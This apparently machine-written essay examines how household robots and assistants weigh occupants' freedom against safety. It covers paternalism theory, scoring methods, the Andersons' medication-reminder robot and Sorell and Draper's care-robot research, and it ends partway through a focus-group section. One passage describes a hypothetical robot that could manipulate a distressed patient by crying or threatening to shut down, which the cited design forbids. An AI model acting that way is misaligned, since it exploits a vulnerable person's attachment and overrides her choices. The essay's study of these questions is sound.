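# How a household AI should weigh its occupants' freedom against their safety and well-being

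## Household AI, paternalism and the weighing of values

Household AI is any artificial intelligence system, such as a robot, smart home, monitor or conversational assistant, that works in a home and can affect its occupants. Occupants are all the people who live there, including those who neither bought the system nor control it. The system might remind a woman to take a tablet, warn her about a wet floor, decline to fetch something or send a message to her son, and any of these acts may protect her but go against her wishes. Its designers therefore have to decide how much weight to give an occupant's autonomy (a person's ability and right to run their own life) against that person's safety and well-being. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers have debated the same conflict for much longer, mostly as a question of paternalism, and many of their distinctions also apply to machines.

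### What household AI can do in late 2026

Most household AI that people own has no hands. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa. ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop device, also offers companionship. Motion sensors, cameras and fall detectors can alert a relative or a call centre when something looks wrong.

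Machines that move about the home are rarer. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 with a couple in Durham. Several times a day, according to ABC News, it rolls into the living room and reminds the husband, who has dementia, to eat lunch or drink water. It asks him whether he wants to exercise before it plays an exercise video. At a trade fair in Wuzhen, China, the telecoms company China Mobile showed a robot dog that switches on the air conditioning when its owner comes home and leads the owner to mislaid objects. 苏 (2026) noted in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that the crowd in the hall spoiled the demonstration of the object search. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, began delivering personal robots to buyers on 1 October at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000) and by November claimed to have built 10,000 of them, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s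 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

Task-by-task assessments give better evidence of ability. In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain rated six household jobs on a five-step scale from early research to full commercial use. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom reached the middle step, "validated in lab". Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash were one step lower, and cooking simple meals was at the bottom.

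Seven months later, on 17 September, the Californian company Figure published a test of its humanoid robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Under the strict scoring described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a living room counted only if all 13 to 15 toys went into the basket, at no more than a minute per toy, and any human intervention for safety made the attempt a failure. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or about 56 per cent, according to company figures reported in Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human behaviour managed 9 per cent. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on the three chores elsewhere, as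 Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a centre for embodied AI at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, said in 苏 that the company's figures still await independent verification.

Early products rely on people for tasks the robot can't do alone. The American company 1X takes pre-orders for NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000 and plans its first US deliveries for 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. NEO will do basic chores by itself. For anything harder, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot and sees the home through its cameras. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X has also initially blocked all cooking, so the company has already decided one question of risk for every household that buys the robot.

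Figure's test measured dexterity, so even a high score would not have helped settle when a robot ought to take a pan out of somebody's hand. The low score matters because a machine that fails at 44 per cent of such chores is poorly suited to steadying a falling man. For now, household AI therefore intervenes mainly through words, messages and refusals.

### The steps of intervention

An intervention is anything the system does to change what an occupant does or who knows of it. In rough order of intrusiveness, a household AI can:

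1. remind the occupant of something, such as a tablet due at eight;
2. advise, which includes warning that a chair has a loose leg;
3. refuse to help, for instance by not bringing a stepladder;
4. tell a relative;
5. call an authority, such as an ambulance service or the police;
6. act physically, by locking a door, shutting off the gas or taking hold of someone.

Circumstances can reverse the order of neighbouring steps. A refusal barely restricts a man who can fetch the stepladder himself, but it amounts to a veto over someone who cannot leave her bed. It can also backfire, since a man refused the ladder may climb on a chair instead. A message to a relative leaves him free to carry on, but he cannot make her forget what she has learned. A reminder every ten minutes may be harder to live with than one phone call a year.

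A household AI that can act physically brings additional dangers. ABC News noted that humanoids can injure people with limited mobility just by tripping and falling. A columnist in Mint described a humanoid at a 2026 robot conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, collapsed and kept jerking until staff pinned it down to switch it off. She demanded a hardware switch that cuts power to the motors whether or not the software responds. Such a switch would also give occupants a last means of refusing an intervention.

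### Paternalism and its limits

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The consent condition excludes many cases, such as a speaker that nags a man about his tablets because he asked it to. But the consent must come from the person whose choice is affected. In the New Hampshire pilot, the wife wrote to the university about a robot, and many of the prompts go to her husband. Her request does not count as his consent, but the yes-or-no question before each exercise session lets him refuse.

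The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may force an adult to act against his will only to protect other people, not for his own physical or moral good. Mill thought that individuals know their own good better than the state does, that respecting people as equals includes respecting their liberty, and that constant protection stops people from developing an independent character. He exempted anyone below the legal age of adulthood, as well as whole colonised peoples, whom he also considered not yet mature. The second exemption now looks badly wrong, and it is a reason to scrutinise any rule that lets one party declare another unfit to choose.

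An example from Mill separates two forms of paternalism. A man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that someone may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river and presumably does not know about the damage. This is soft paternalism, which allows interference only where a choice may be uninformed or not truly voluntary. Once the man shows that he knows the state of the bridge and still means to cross, a soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist may still stop him, because hard paternalism allows interference even with an informed and voluntary choice. Laws that compel adults to wear seat belts are a familiar example of hard paternalism, although their defenders also give a soft paternalist reason, that people misjudge distant risks.

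Preventing harm to others can justify intervening without any appeal to paternalism. If an occupant leaves the gas on in a block of flats, the neighbours' safety justifies an alarm whether or not he cares about his own. The same alarm would be paternalistic if its purpose were to protect him. This distinction is harder to draw within a family, because nearly every injury to one member burdens the others. A daughter whose father breaks his hip, for example, may spend months looking after him. Counting such burdens as harm to others would leave almost no choice at home private, but ignoring them entirely would deny relatives a say over work that falls on them. A device also often acts on a whole household at once, so a stove lock that protects one confused occupant stops everyone else from using the stove.

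Soft paternalism depends on knowing whether a choice is really the person's own. The usual test is decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A woman with early dementia may be well able to decide whether to go out in the rain but unable to judge a loan agreement, and a man who can do both at noon may be unable to do either when drunk at midnight. A diagnosis therefore does not settle whether someone has capacity, and neither does an unwise choice, since people with full capacity make unwise choices daily. This makes capacity difficult for a household AI to assess. It can see through a camera that a man is swaying, but it has to infer from his speech and habits, or ask him, whether he understands and accepts the risk. Temporary incapacity is harder to handle than permanent incapacity, because the person will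 soon be able to decide for himself and may resent what others did in the meantime.

It may be wrong to remove a danger even when others are right that it exists. Dignity of risk is the idea that being free to take reasonable risks is part of being treated with respect. It grew out of work with disabled people. In Sweden in the late 1960s, Bengt Nirje ran a group in which people with intellectual disabilities planned their own outings and were free to make mistakes. The American writer Robert Perske named the idea in 1972, writing, "There can be crippling indignity in safety." He meant prudent risks and excluded dangers that are sure to end in disaster. Protection can also make older people less safe over time, because those whose carers do everything for them can lose the ability to look after themselves. But carers also have a duty of care, and a common compromise is to choose the least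 restrictive measure that deals with the danger.

### Three ways of combining values

Suppose an older man who lives alone climbs on a chair to change a light bulb, and his home system detects this. The system can warn him, call his daughter, or do nothing. A designer has given each action two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it respects his autonomy and one for how safe it leaves him. The numbers are invented.

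The simplest method is a weighted sum. The designer picks a weight *w* for autonomy, safety takes the remaining 1 − *w*, and the system chooses the action with the highest total:

total = *w* × autonomy score + (1 − *w*) × safety score

| Action | Autonomy score | Safety score | Total at *w* = 0.9 | Total at *w* = 0.6 | Total at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.92** | 0.68 | 0.36 |
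| Warn him | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | **0.72** | 0.64 |
| Call his daughter | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.48 | **0.76** |

With the same man, chair and scores, the system keeps quiet above two-thirds (for example, at 0.9), warns between one-third and two-thirds (0.6), and phones below one-third (0.2).

A weighted sum does not always lead to the compromise. If warning him scored 0.5 on both values, perhaps because a sudden voice might startle him, its total would be 0.5 whatever the weight. The better of the two extreme actions always totals at least 0.57, so the AI would never choose the warning. An option that most people would call the sensible middle course can therefore be ruled out even though nobody decided against it.

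Under strict priority, the designer ranks the values, and the higher one always wins, however much of the lower one is lost. The lower value only breaks ties. If autonomy comes first, as some ethicists propose for care robots, the system does nothing, because doing nothing has the highest autonomy score, 1.0. If safety comes first, it calls the daughter. Neither ranking leads it to warn him, although a warning would reduce his autonomy only a little and make him a good deal safer. The advantage of strict priority is predictability. If autonomy ranks first, an occupant can know in advance that no number of small safety gains will override his choice. Designers who want some of both can set a minimum, for example by ruling out any action with a safety score below 0.5 and then choosing the remaining action that best respects autonomy. With the scores in the table, that rule selects the warning.

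A third method derives a principle from verdicts about cases. People whose judgement the designer trusts, such as ethicists or nurses, say which action is right in each example, and a program searches for a principle that fits all their answers. Researchers have built a medication-reminder robot around such a principle. In the chair case, suppose that a warning always reduces autonomy by 0.2. The judges would leave the man alone if a warning added only 0.1 of safety, but would warn him if it added 0.4. Both "warn if the gain is at least 0.4" and "warn if the gain is at least 0.2" fit these verdicts, but the two rules disagree about a gain of 0.3, which the judges haven't considered. More examples narrow the gap, but the principle will also reflect whatever the judges have in common, including their blind spots. The method is attractive because nobody has to name a weight, and most people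 find it easier to say what should happen to the man on the chair than whether his freedom is worth 0.6.

### Where the scores come from, and whether values can be traded

The scores can matter as much as the weights, though arguments about a system like this tend to focus on the weights. If *w* stays at 0.6 but the safety score for doing nothing rises from 0.2 to 0.35, because the chair is low and the man is steady, doing nothing totals 0.74 and beats the warning, so the system stays silent. If instead the man has told his daughter he is happy for the system to ring her, the autonomy score for the call might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the call would win with 0.90 at the same *w*.

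The effect of a weight also depends on the scale it multiplies. If the designer scores safety out of ten but leaves autonomy out of one, the "60 per cent autonomy" setting produces totals of 1.4 for doing nothing, 2.88 for warning and 3.72 for calling the daughter. Calling has the highest total, so the system phones her. A buyer who sees only the setting could not know this would happen.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 also causes trouble, because the scale has no room below zero for the difference between a bruise and a death. Suppose the man is on the roof, doing nothing scores 0 for safety, and a call would make him perfectly safe. At *w* = 0.6, doing nothing totals 0.60 and calling totals 0.52, so the system would still not call. A safety score could instead multiply the probability of each injury by its severity, which is closer to how engineers treat risk, but someone must still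 decide how bad a broken hip is for a man who dreads hospitals.

The table has no scores for privacy or harmony (good relations among the people who share a home), so neither affects the result. It also treats each climb as a separate event, which leaves out the cumulative effect of repeated calls to the daughter. One call may be a small thing, but a call every time he reaches for a high shelf turns his home into a place where his family supervises him.

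A deeper objection is that autonomy should not be weighed against other values at all. On Mill's view, the man's own good gives nobody a right to compel him, so it should not count when the system considers forcing him. Giving autonomy strict priority comes closer to this idea, but it still treats autonomy as an amount to maximise, when a right is more like a limit on what others may do. Defenders of weighing reply that people make such trades all the time. The man on the chair has just accepted some danger to change his own light bulb, and a system that must choose between silence and a warning will favour one value or the other even if nobody assigns explicit weights. This is a good reply to the claim that freedom and safety cannot be compared. It does less to show that somebody else may compare them for him, since a manufacturer or a daughter who sets the weights is trading the man's safety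 and independence rather than their own.

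## A medication robot and the patient who refuses

Before robots could plan with language models, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built a prototype robot that had to decide what to do when a patient refused a tablet. They had published their first programs for ethical decisions in 2005 and kept developing the idea for more than a decade. The robot could accept the refusal, remind the patient again or notify an overseer, typically a doctor. Its skills look modest now, but the Andersons published their scores and rules, so a reader can work out when the robot would notify the overseer.

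### From an advice program to a robot

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 argument that people have several duties at once, each binding unless another overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Defenders of this view held that it is usually obvious in a particular case which duty should take priority, and they gave no general rule for deciding. The Andersons thought a computer could derive such a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

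MedEthEx, a program published in 2006, advised health workers whose patients had refused a recommended treatment. Under the rule it learned, a worker should try again to change the patient's mind only if the decision was less than fully autonomous, perhaps because of pain or a misunderstanding, and accepting it would cause some harm or lose a large benefit. This is soft paternalism, since a free and informed refusal stands even if it seriously harms the patient.

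The Andersons then turned to reminders, first with a system named EthEl and by 2010 with Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In their own account, Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medication, talk and e-mail the overseer. The overseer first entered five facts about the drug:

1. when the patient should take it;
2. the greatest harm that skipping it could do (for example none, some or considerable);
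3. how many hours that harm would take to occur;
4. the greatest benefit to expect from taking it;
5. how many hours it would take for that benefit to be lost.

By then the Andersons had dropped the condition about free and informed refusals. They assumed a competent adult patient, yet Nao was to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. In effect they had moved from soft to hard paternalism, although a robot that can only nag and send e-mails interferes far less than one that could force someone to take a tablet.

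### How example cases become a rule

*GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) presents a program that builds such rules with an ethicist. The program, GenEth, uses inductive logic programming, which infers a general rule from examples. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, in this case notifying the overseer or keeping quiet. For each example, the ethicist names the right action and scores how far each action satisfies a duty (a positive number) or violates it (a negative one). GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's, and the rule uses only these differences.

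GenEth starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. Whenever the ethicist enters a case, the program also stores its reverse as an example of a wrong verdict. It then raises the minimum differences the rule requires, one step at a time, until the rule no longer produces any wrong verdict. If this also excludes a right verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. The finished rule fits every example. It also gives answers for cases nobody has entered, because the program tightens it no more than necessary.

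In the first case of the published session, skipping a dose would harm the patient, and the ethicist chose to notify. In the second, the dose would only make the patient more comfortable, and the ethicist chose not to notify. GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit, because the ethicist had chosen the action without the benefit. The ethicist rejected that duty, and the program prompted for another feature that could make not notifying the better choice. The ethicist entered respect for autonomy, which was then added to the rule.

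The ethicist then entered a dose that would eliminate debilitating symptoms and again chose to notify. This case had the same scores as the comfort dose, for which the ethicist had made the opposite choice. To remove the contradiction, the ethicist widened the benefit scale from one step to two in each direction. In the last case, the dose offered a small benefit, but the patient did not respond. The overseer needed to know this, so the ethicist added a duty to maximise interaction.

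The table shows the score for notifying minus the score for keeping quiet. The zeros in the top three rows are assumptions for duties that the published cases omit or don't score.

| Dose the patient has not taken | Harm prevented | Benefit | Respect for autonomy | Interaction | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping it causes harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | Keep quiet |
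| Considerable benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Small benefit, patient unresponsive | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Notify |

From these cases GenEth derived a rule with four clauses. One action is preferable to the other if any of the following holds:

- it does better on preventing harm by at least 1;
- it does better on interaction by at least 1;
- it does better on benefit by at least 3;
- it falls short by no more than 1 on harm, autonomy and interaction, and by no more than 3 on benefit.

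### One refusal, two drugs

Suppose the patient refuses a painkiller for a mild ache, which matches the published case of a small benefit. Notifying the doctor scores +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and keeping quiet scores the reverse. Notifying is therefore ahead by 2 on benefit, which is less than the required 3, and it fails the last clause because it is behind by 2 on autonomy. Keeping quiet satisfies the last clause because it is behind by only 2 on benefit, so the robot accepts the refusal.

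Suppose the drug prevents seizures. Notifying the doctor scores +1 on preventing harm and keeping quiet scores −1. Notifying leads by 2, and a lead of 1 is enough, so the robot e-mails the doctor. The patient's autonomy suffers exactly as much as with the painkiller, but this doesn't affect the result because the harm clause does not mention autonomy.

The robot accounts for time using the hours that the doctor supplied. In an invented example with fractional scores, the harm of missing the seizure drug builds up evenly over four hours. The difference in score between notifying and keeping quiet then rises from 0 to 2, passing 1 after two hours. The robot can accept the refusal until that point, after which it sends the e-mail. For a drug with a considerable benefit that fades over the same four hours, the difference passes 3 after three hours. The painkiller's difference never exceeds 2,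 so the robot never reports that refusal.

The robot may also let a patient put off a drug at first but later seek help over the same drug. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a hypothetical resident of an assisted-living facility who is deep in conversation when EthEl reminds him about a medicine for his comfort. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts. Later, he is close to the point at which, according to a doctor, he will soon be in much pain. EthEl reminds him again, but he ignores it. The robot explains the problem to him without success, then fetches a nurse.

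Even a soft paternalist can easily defend fetching the nurse once, because she can find out whether the man has understood what he is refusing. Reporting him every day is much harder to defend. None of the four duties in the GenEth rule records that the patient has already explained his reasons to a doctor and has not changed his mind. The doctor could stop the reports by lowering the harm entry, but the patient doesn't control any entry.

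### Six actions and seven duties

The Andersons later gave Nao more to do, working with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. The robot described by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, chose among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who does not comply, notifying the overseer and seeking a task. It had seven duties:

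1. honour commitments;
2. maintain its own readiness;
3. minimise harm to the patient;
4. maximise good to the patient;
5. minimise non-interaction;
6. maximise respect for autonomy;
7. prevent the patient from staying immobile.

Ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication", "persistent immobility" and "ignored warning", determined how each action scored on each duty. The robot then used a learned rule to compare the actions in pairs, sorted them and carried out the top one. It repeated this about ten times a second, so the ranking could change as soon as the patient answered or the battery ran down.

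In the published example, all six actions score 0 on harm, non-interaction and immobility. They differ on the other four duties:

| Action | Autonomy | Good | Commitments | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Remind** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Warn | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Seek task | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The robot reminds the patient. Charging would have been better for its readiness, and seeking a task would have been better for the patient's good, but only the reminder honours a commitment. As expected, more intrusive actions have worse autonomy scores. A warning lowers the score by 1 and a report to the overseer lowers it by 2. A reminder leaves it unchanged, which seems right for a first reminder. But the Andersons wrote in Scientific American that reminding a patient too often violates autonomy, so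 the score should worsen with repetition.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both a simulated and a physical version of this robot, which is evidence that the procedure can run a machine. For evidence that it makes the right decisions, the Andersons relied instead on a test with ethicists.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that did not require defining intelligence. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) adapted his idea to ethics by giving the same dilemmas to their program and to ethicists and counting how often the answers matched. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took part, including the project's own.

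The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. The project's ethicist agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent, disagreeing on three, three, four and seven questions. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases from which GenEth had derived its rules. The program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned from those cases, so they tested whether other ethicists shared them. Only the remaining 40 per cent tested how well the rules extend to new cases.

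A majority of the ethicists sided with the program on all 28 questions. The Andersons took this as a consensus, which seems too strong given their own figures. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so the ethicists must have split three to two on six of them. The project's own ethicist always sided with the program, so the four outsiders divided evenly on those six.

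This matters because the Andersons also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. An even split among independent judges looks like genuine disagreement, and if so, six of the 28 questions should have gone to a human. The Andersons expected clearer wording to bring more agreement. They also noted that disagreement was greatest over treatment refusal, where they thought people were less likely to use a machine. That second point is only partly reassuring, because a patient who refuses a prescribed tablet is also refusing treatment. Agreement was higher on the reminder questions, but the test was done on paper, without patients.

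### Whether ethicists are the right judges

Even if the ethicists had agreed on everything, their agreement might still be the wrong standard for a robot in somebody's home. The Andersons' main argument for this standard is that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They also limited each rule to a narrow field, where agreement is easier to reach than on ethics in general. Where ethicists differ, the Andersons argued, GenEth shows whether they disagree about which features matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much weight each should get.

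The philosopher Misselhorn (2019) rejected this standard in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*. She doubted that ethics has experts in the way other disciplines do, because reasonable people hold many incompatible views of the good life. In her view, a moral decision must be justified in terms of the concerns of the people it affects. In elder care, these are primarily the person receiving care, the relatives and the carers, and asking them is the least paternalistic way to learn what matters to them.

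Misselhorn is right about the most important decision here. Ethicists can spot an inconsistent rule or an overlooked duty, but they have no special knowledge of how much a clear head in the afternoon is worth to a woman whose tablets make her drowsy. The strongest argument for consulting them is that people's own answers can be distorted. An old man who feels useless, for example, may ask for less care than he is entitled to. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Misselhorn accepted this danger, but proposed to address it by discussing people's answers in interviews and focus groups that include ethicists.

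Her alternative begins with interviews to find out which values older people care about. The system then shows its user a series of scenarios, such as a robot that keeps intervening when someone has not moved for a while, and asks which option the user prefers. It uses the answers to rank the user's values, and adjusts the ranking as the user comments on its decisions. A user who ranks autonomy high and worries little about accidents would get fewer and gentler interventions. In 2019 this was a plan without a working system. A general fondness for independence also does not settle whether a man wants his doctor to hear about a missed seizure drug, so the system would have to ask him about that drug specifically.

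GenEth accepts whatever verdicts someone types in, so a patient could enter them as easily as an ethicist could. The Andersons chose to use ethicists, and they could have chosen patients instead without rewriting the algorithm.

### What the number for a refusal leaves out

GenEth scores every spoken refusal the same way, with −1 on autonomy for notifying and +1 for keeping quiet. But one man may refuse his water tablet because he has a long bus journey ahead and knows what he is doing, while another may refuse it because he believes he took it an hour ago. Nearly everyone would treat these refusals differently, and so would MedEthEx, which took account of how free and informed a decision was.

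Misselhorn made a similar complaint about the duties in the Andersons' early system, which weighed only autonomy, benefit and harm. She argued that care also involves dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a robot collects, and that physical health and mental well-being need separate treatment. The Andersons' best answer is that their list was never final. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a new feature or a finer scale. An ethicist who entered both men with the water tablets would soon have to add a feature for understanding. This is a good answer as far as the rule goes, but the robot would still have to find out which man it is dealing with, and the doctor's five facts would not help.

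The rule only checks whether a difference reaches a threshold, so a score of −1 on autonomy does not mean that a refusal is worth one unit of harm. The scores also provide no independent support for a verdict. Considerable benefit scores 2 because the ethicist needed some way to distinguish it from small benefit.

A weighted sum works as well as GenEth's rule for the four medication cases, although Anderson and Anderson said they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights for each duty cannot capture how duties interact. Invented weights of 2 for harm, 1 for autonomy, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for interaction reproduce every verdict in the table. The two methods can disagree when notifying would prevent a small harm but severely violate autonomy. A weighted sum could favour not notifying, while GenEth's rule would still notify, because a lead of 1 on preventing harm is enough whatever happens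 to autonomy. The rule therefore gives preventing harm something close to strict priority, which the ethicist never chose. The loss of autonomy was the same in all four cases, so no example showed what should happen when it is larger.

### Outside the example cases

The same thing can happen wherever the examples leave a gap. Suppose a drug's benefit lies between small and considerable, and notifying scores +1 on benefit while keeping quiet scores −2 (invented values on the published scale). Notifying is ahead by 3, which satisfies the benefit clause, but the last clause allows keeping quiet to be behind by 3. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other, so they count as equally good and the robot may do either. The published cases avoid this because the two actions' scores are always equal and opposite, so the differences are always even. Anderson and Anderson planned to drop that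 symmetry.

A verdict can also apply to more cases than the judges intended. In the driving examples, an ethicist decided that an automated system should take control from someone who is driving far over the speed limit without an excuse. The clause that GenEth learned requires a difference of only 1 on keeping to the limit, as long as taking over endangers no one. If mild speeding scores one step in each direction (these scores are again invented), the system would take over for that too.

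The doctor states what harm may follow if the patient skips the drug, but the robot's calculation leaves out harm from taking it. If a woman refuses her painkiller because yesterday's dose made her faint, the robot accepts her refusal and tells nobody, although her doctor would want to know.

Assuming that the patient is a competent adult also leaves out many likely users. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment and lists medication reminders among the robots' tasks. The condition affects nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over. Some of these people can decide about their tablets and others cannot, and the Andersons' examples don't show how to tell them apart.

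The Andersons called the answers for cases no one had judged provisional, and their method makes mistakes easier to find. Each clause of the rule can be traced to the cases that produced it, so a nurse who asks why the robot contacted her could see the example it followed. An ethicist can then correct the rule by adding a case. But as the Andersons explained in Scientific American, the learning takes place while engineers design the software. A patient subject to a bad rule therefore has to wait until someone releases a better one.

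### A fixed limit on persuasion

The Andersons' rule ranks the available actions but never forbids one outright. Jason Wilson of Tufts University wanted to forbid some actions from the start. *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* describes Patty, a distressed woman who does not want to take her medication and has become attached to her home robot, SAM. SAM could exploit that attachment by crying or threatening to shut down. This might well work, but a fixed constraint forbids such manipulation, however much good the medication would do. SAM could also give her the drug against her will, which Wilson compares to battery. That leaves reasoning with Patty or expressing concern. To choose between them, SAM simulates the results of each, adds up their expected value and adjusts the total for empathy. Expressing concern may score higher even if Patty misses her dose, because it builds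 trust for later.

A fixed limit guards against manipulation better than a score would. GenEth could add a duty not to manipulate, but the harm clause in a rule like the one above would still let a dangerous missed dose override it. Wilson's limit protects Patty even then, when the robot has the strongest reason to pressure her. Someone still has to write the constraint and decide where encouragement ends and manipulation begins, and a robot that "sounds worried" is close to that line. There is little evidence for the rest of the design. Wilson's model of empathy produced ratings that closely matched human judgements on trolley problems, in which one person dies to save five, but he had not yet tested it on a robot with a patient. Trolley problems involve a single choice about strangers, so they don't show how well the model would work for Patty, who will deal with SAM again at the next dose.

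## A care robot and the older person who prefers a risk

GenEth's rule for medication reminders would require reporting a patient whenever a missed dose could harm him, however much the report intruded on his autonomy. At about the same time, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) proposed nearly the opposite ranking for a companion robot, with the user's autonomy normally coming before both safety and contact with other people. The ethicists Tom Sorell of the University of Warwick and Heather Draper of the University of Birmingham belonged to ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot for older people's homes.

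Care-O-bot can fetch and carry things, remind its user of appointments, make video calls and summon help after a fall. It can tell its user from visitors and gives the user's orders more authority. Sorell and Draper consider a user who lives alone and is growing frail but has no cognitive impairment, and their argument depends on that last condition.

### Why autonomy comes first

The argument runs roughly as follows:

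1. An older person at home is an adult with a life of their own to lead.
2. Other adults may choose their company, ignore advice and take risks with their health, even if their families disapprove.
3. Anyone who wants to treat older adults differently must show that something about old age makes people less able to run their own lives.
4. Poor mobility and a worsening memory do not show this. Many younger people are forgetful or can't move about after an accident, and nobody takes them to be incapable of making decisions.
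5. Older people without cognitive impairment therefore keep the same freedom, including the right to make mistakes and take the consequences.
6. Frailty and isolation can make this freedom hard to use, so a robot that compensates for them should serve the life its user has chosen.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about mobility and memory, which is convincing. A woman of 80 who struggles to get out of her chair has the same practical problem as a man of 30 with a broken leg, and neither problem affects the ability to decide. But the argument shows only that older and younger adults should be treated equally, not how much freedom either should have. A hard paternalist who would make everyone wear a seat belt could accept all six steps.

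Sorell and Draper named six values for the design of such a robot. They defined autonomy as being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them, and they let it limit the other five:

| Value | Meaning | What it means for the robot if autonomy comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Being able to avoid pain or harm | The user can switch off prompts to use a walking frame |
| Privacy | Pursuing one's goals unobserved | The robot normally reports nothing to outsiders |
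| Social connectedness | Regular contact with friends and loved ones | The user decides whom to see, and may choose nobody |
| Independence | Carrying out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | The robot makes up for weakness, so the user relies less on others |
| Enablement | Having the means to carry out one's choices | The robot may decline to do what the user can do alone, ideally under an agreement made beforehand |

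### How much harm is too much

Sorell and Draper put autonomy above safety partly because many threats to safety end in minor or at least survivable injuries, and adults normally decide for themselves whether to risk those. Someone who would rather have bruises for a week than stay seated may therefore get up. Autonomy gives way only when the threat is to life or of major harm. A fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but Sorell and Draper still wanted this high threshold because a very cautious one would leave an old person with hardly any choices.

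This is much closer to setting a minimum safety score, as in the example of the man on the chair, than to strict priority. Two people could accept such a rule and still disagree about nearly every case, because one sets the minimum at a broken wrist and the other at a broken hip.

Falls are the hardest case. The ethicists Sorell and Draper thought that a competent user might even decide what counts as an emergency, so a person who has fallen and can cope need not have rescuers at the door. Another reason they gave for not telling the family about a fall is that people learn what they can still do by trying it unobserved, and can then plan around their limits. Yet they accepted that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes, without specifying which falls. A robot could meet most of their concerns by asking the user whether she is all right. It would keep quiet if she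 says she is, and call for help if she does not answer, because she may be in no state to decide.

Sorell and Draper also discussed a case from Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, University of Sheffield researchers who write on robot ethics. A user orders a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper held that the robot should refuse even if the request was competent, because it normally couldn't tell. But the same reasoning would justify overriding a user who leaves the walking frame in the corner, since the robot can't tell whether that decision is competent either. A better reason to refuse is that the fall would almost certainly be fatal and the robot would be doing the killing. A human helper could refuse on the same grounds without claiming any general right to overrule the person.

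### What older people and carers thought

ACCOMPANY then asked potential users and carers about such conflicts. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, informal carers (relatives and friends) and paid carers met in separate groups and discussed four invented scenarios.

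In one of them, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. He doesn't want it to alert his daughters-in-law. Once, he lay on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent days in bed while they took turns staying with him. They have since removed his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls and to block the website where he plays poker.

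All three kinds of group agreed that old age was no reason to take decisions away from people, but they differed over what to do when the two sides could not agree. The older participants looked for a compromise but tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail if there was none. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and were the least willing to make concessions. One paid carer in the UK would have told Louis to accept the alerts, "else we can't support you staying at home any more".

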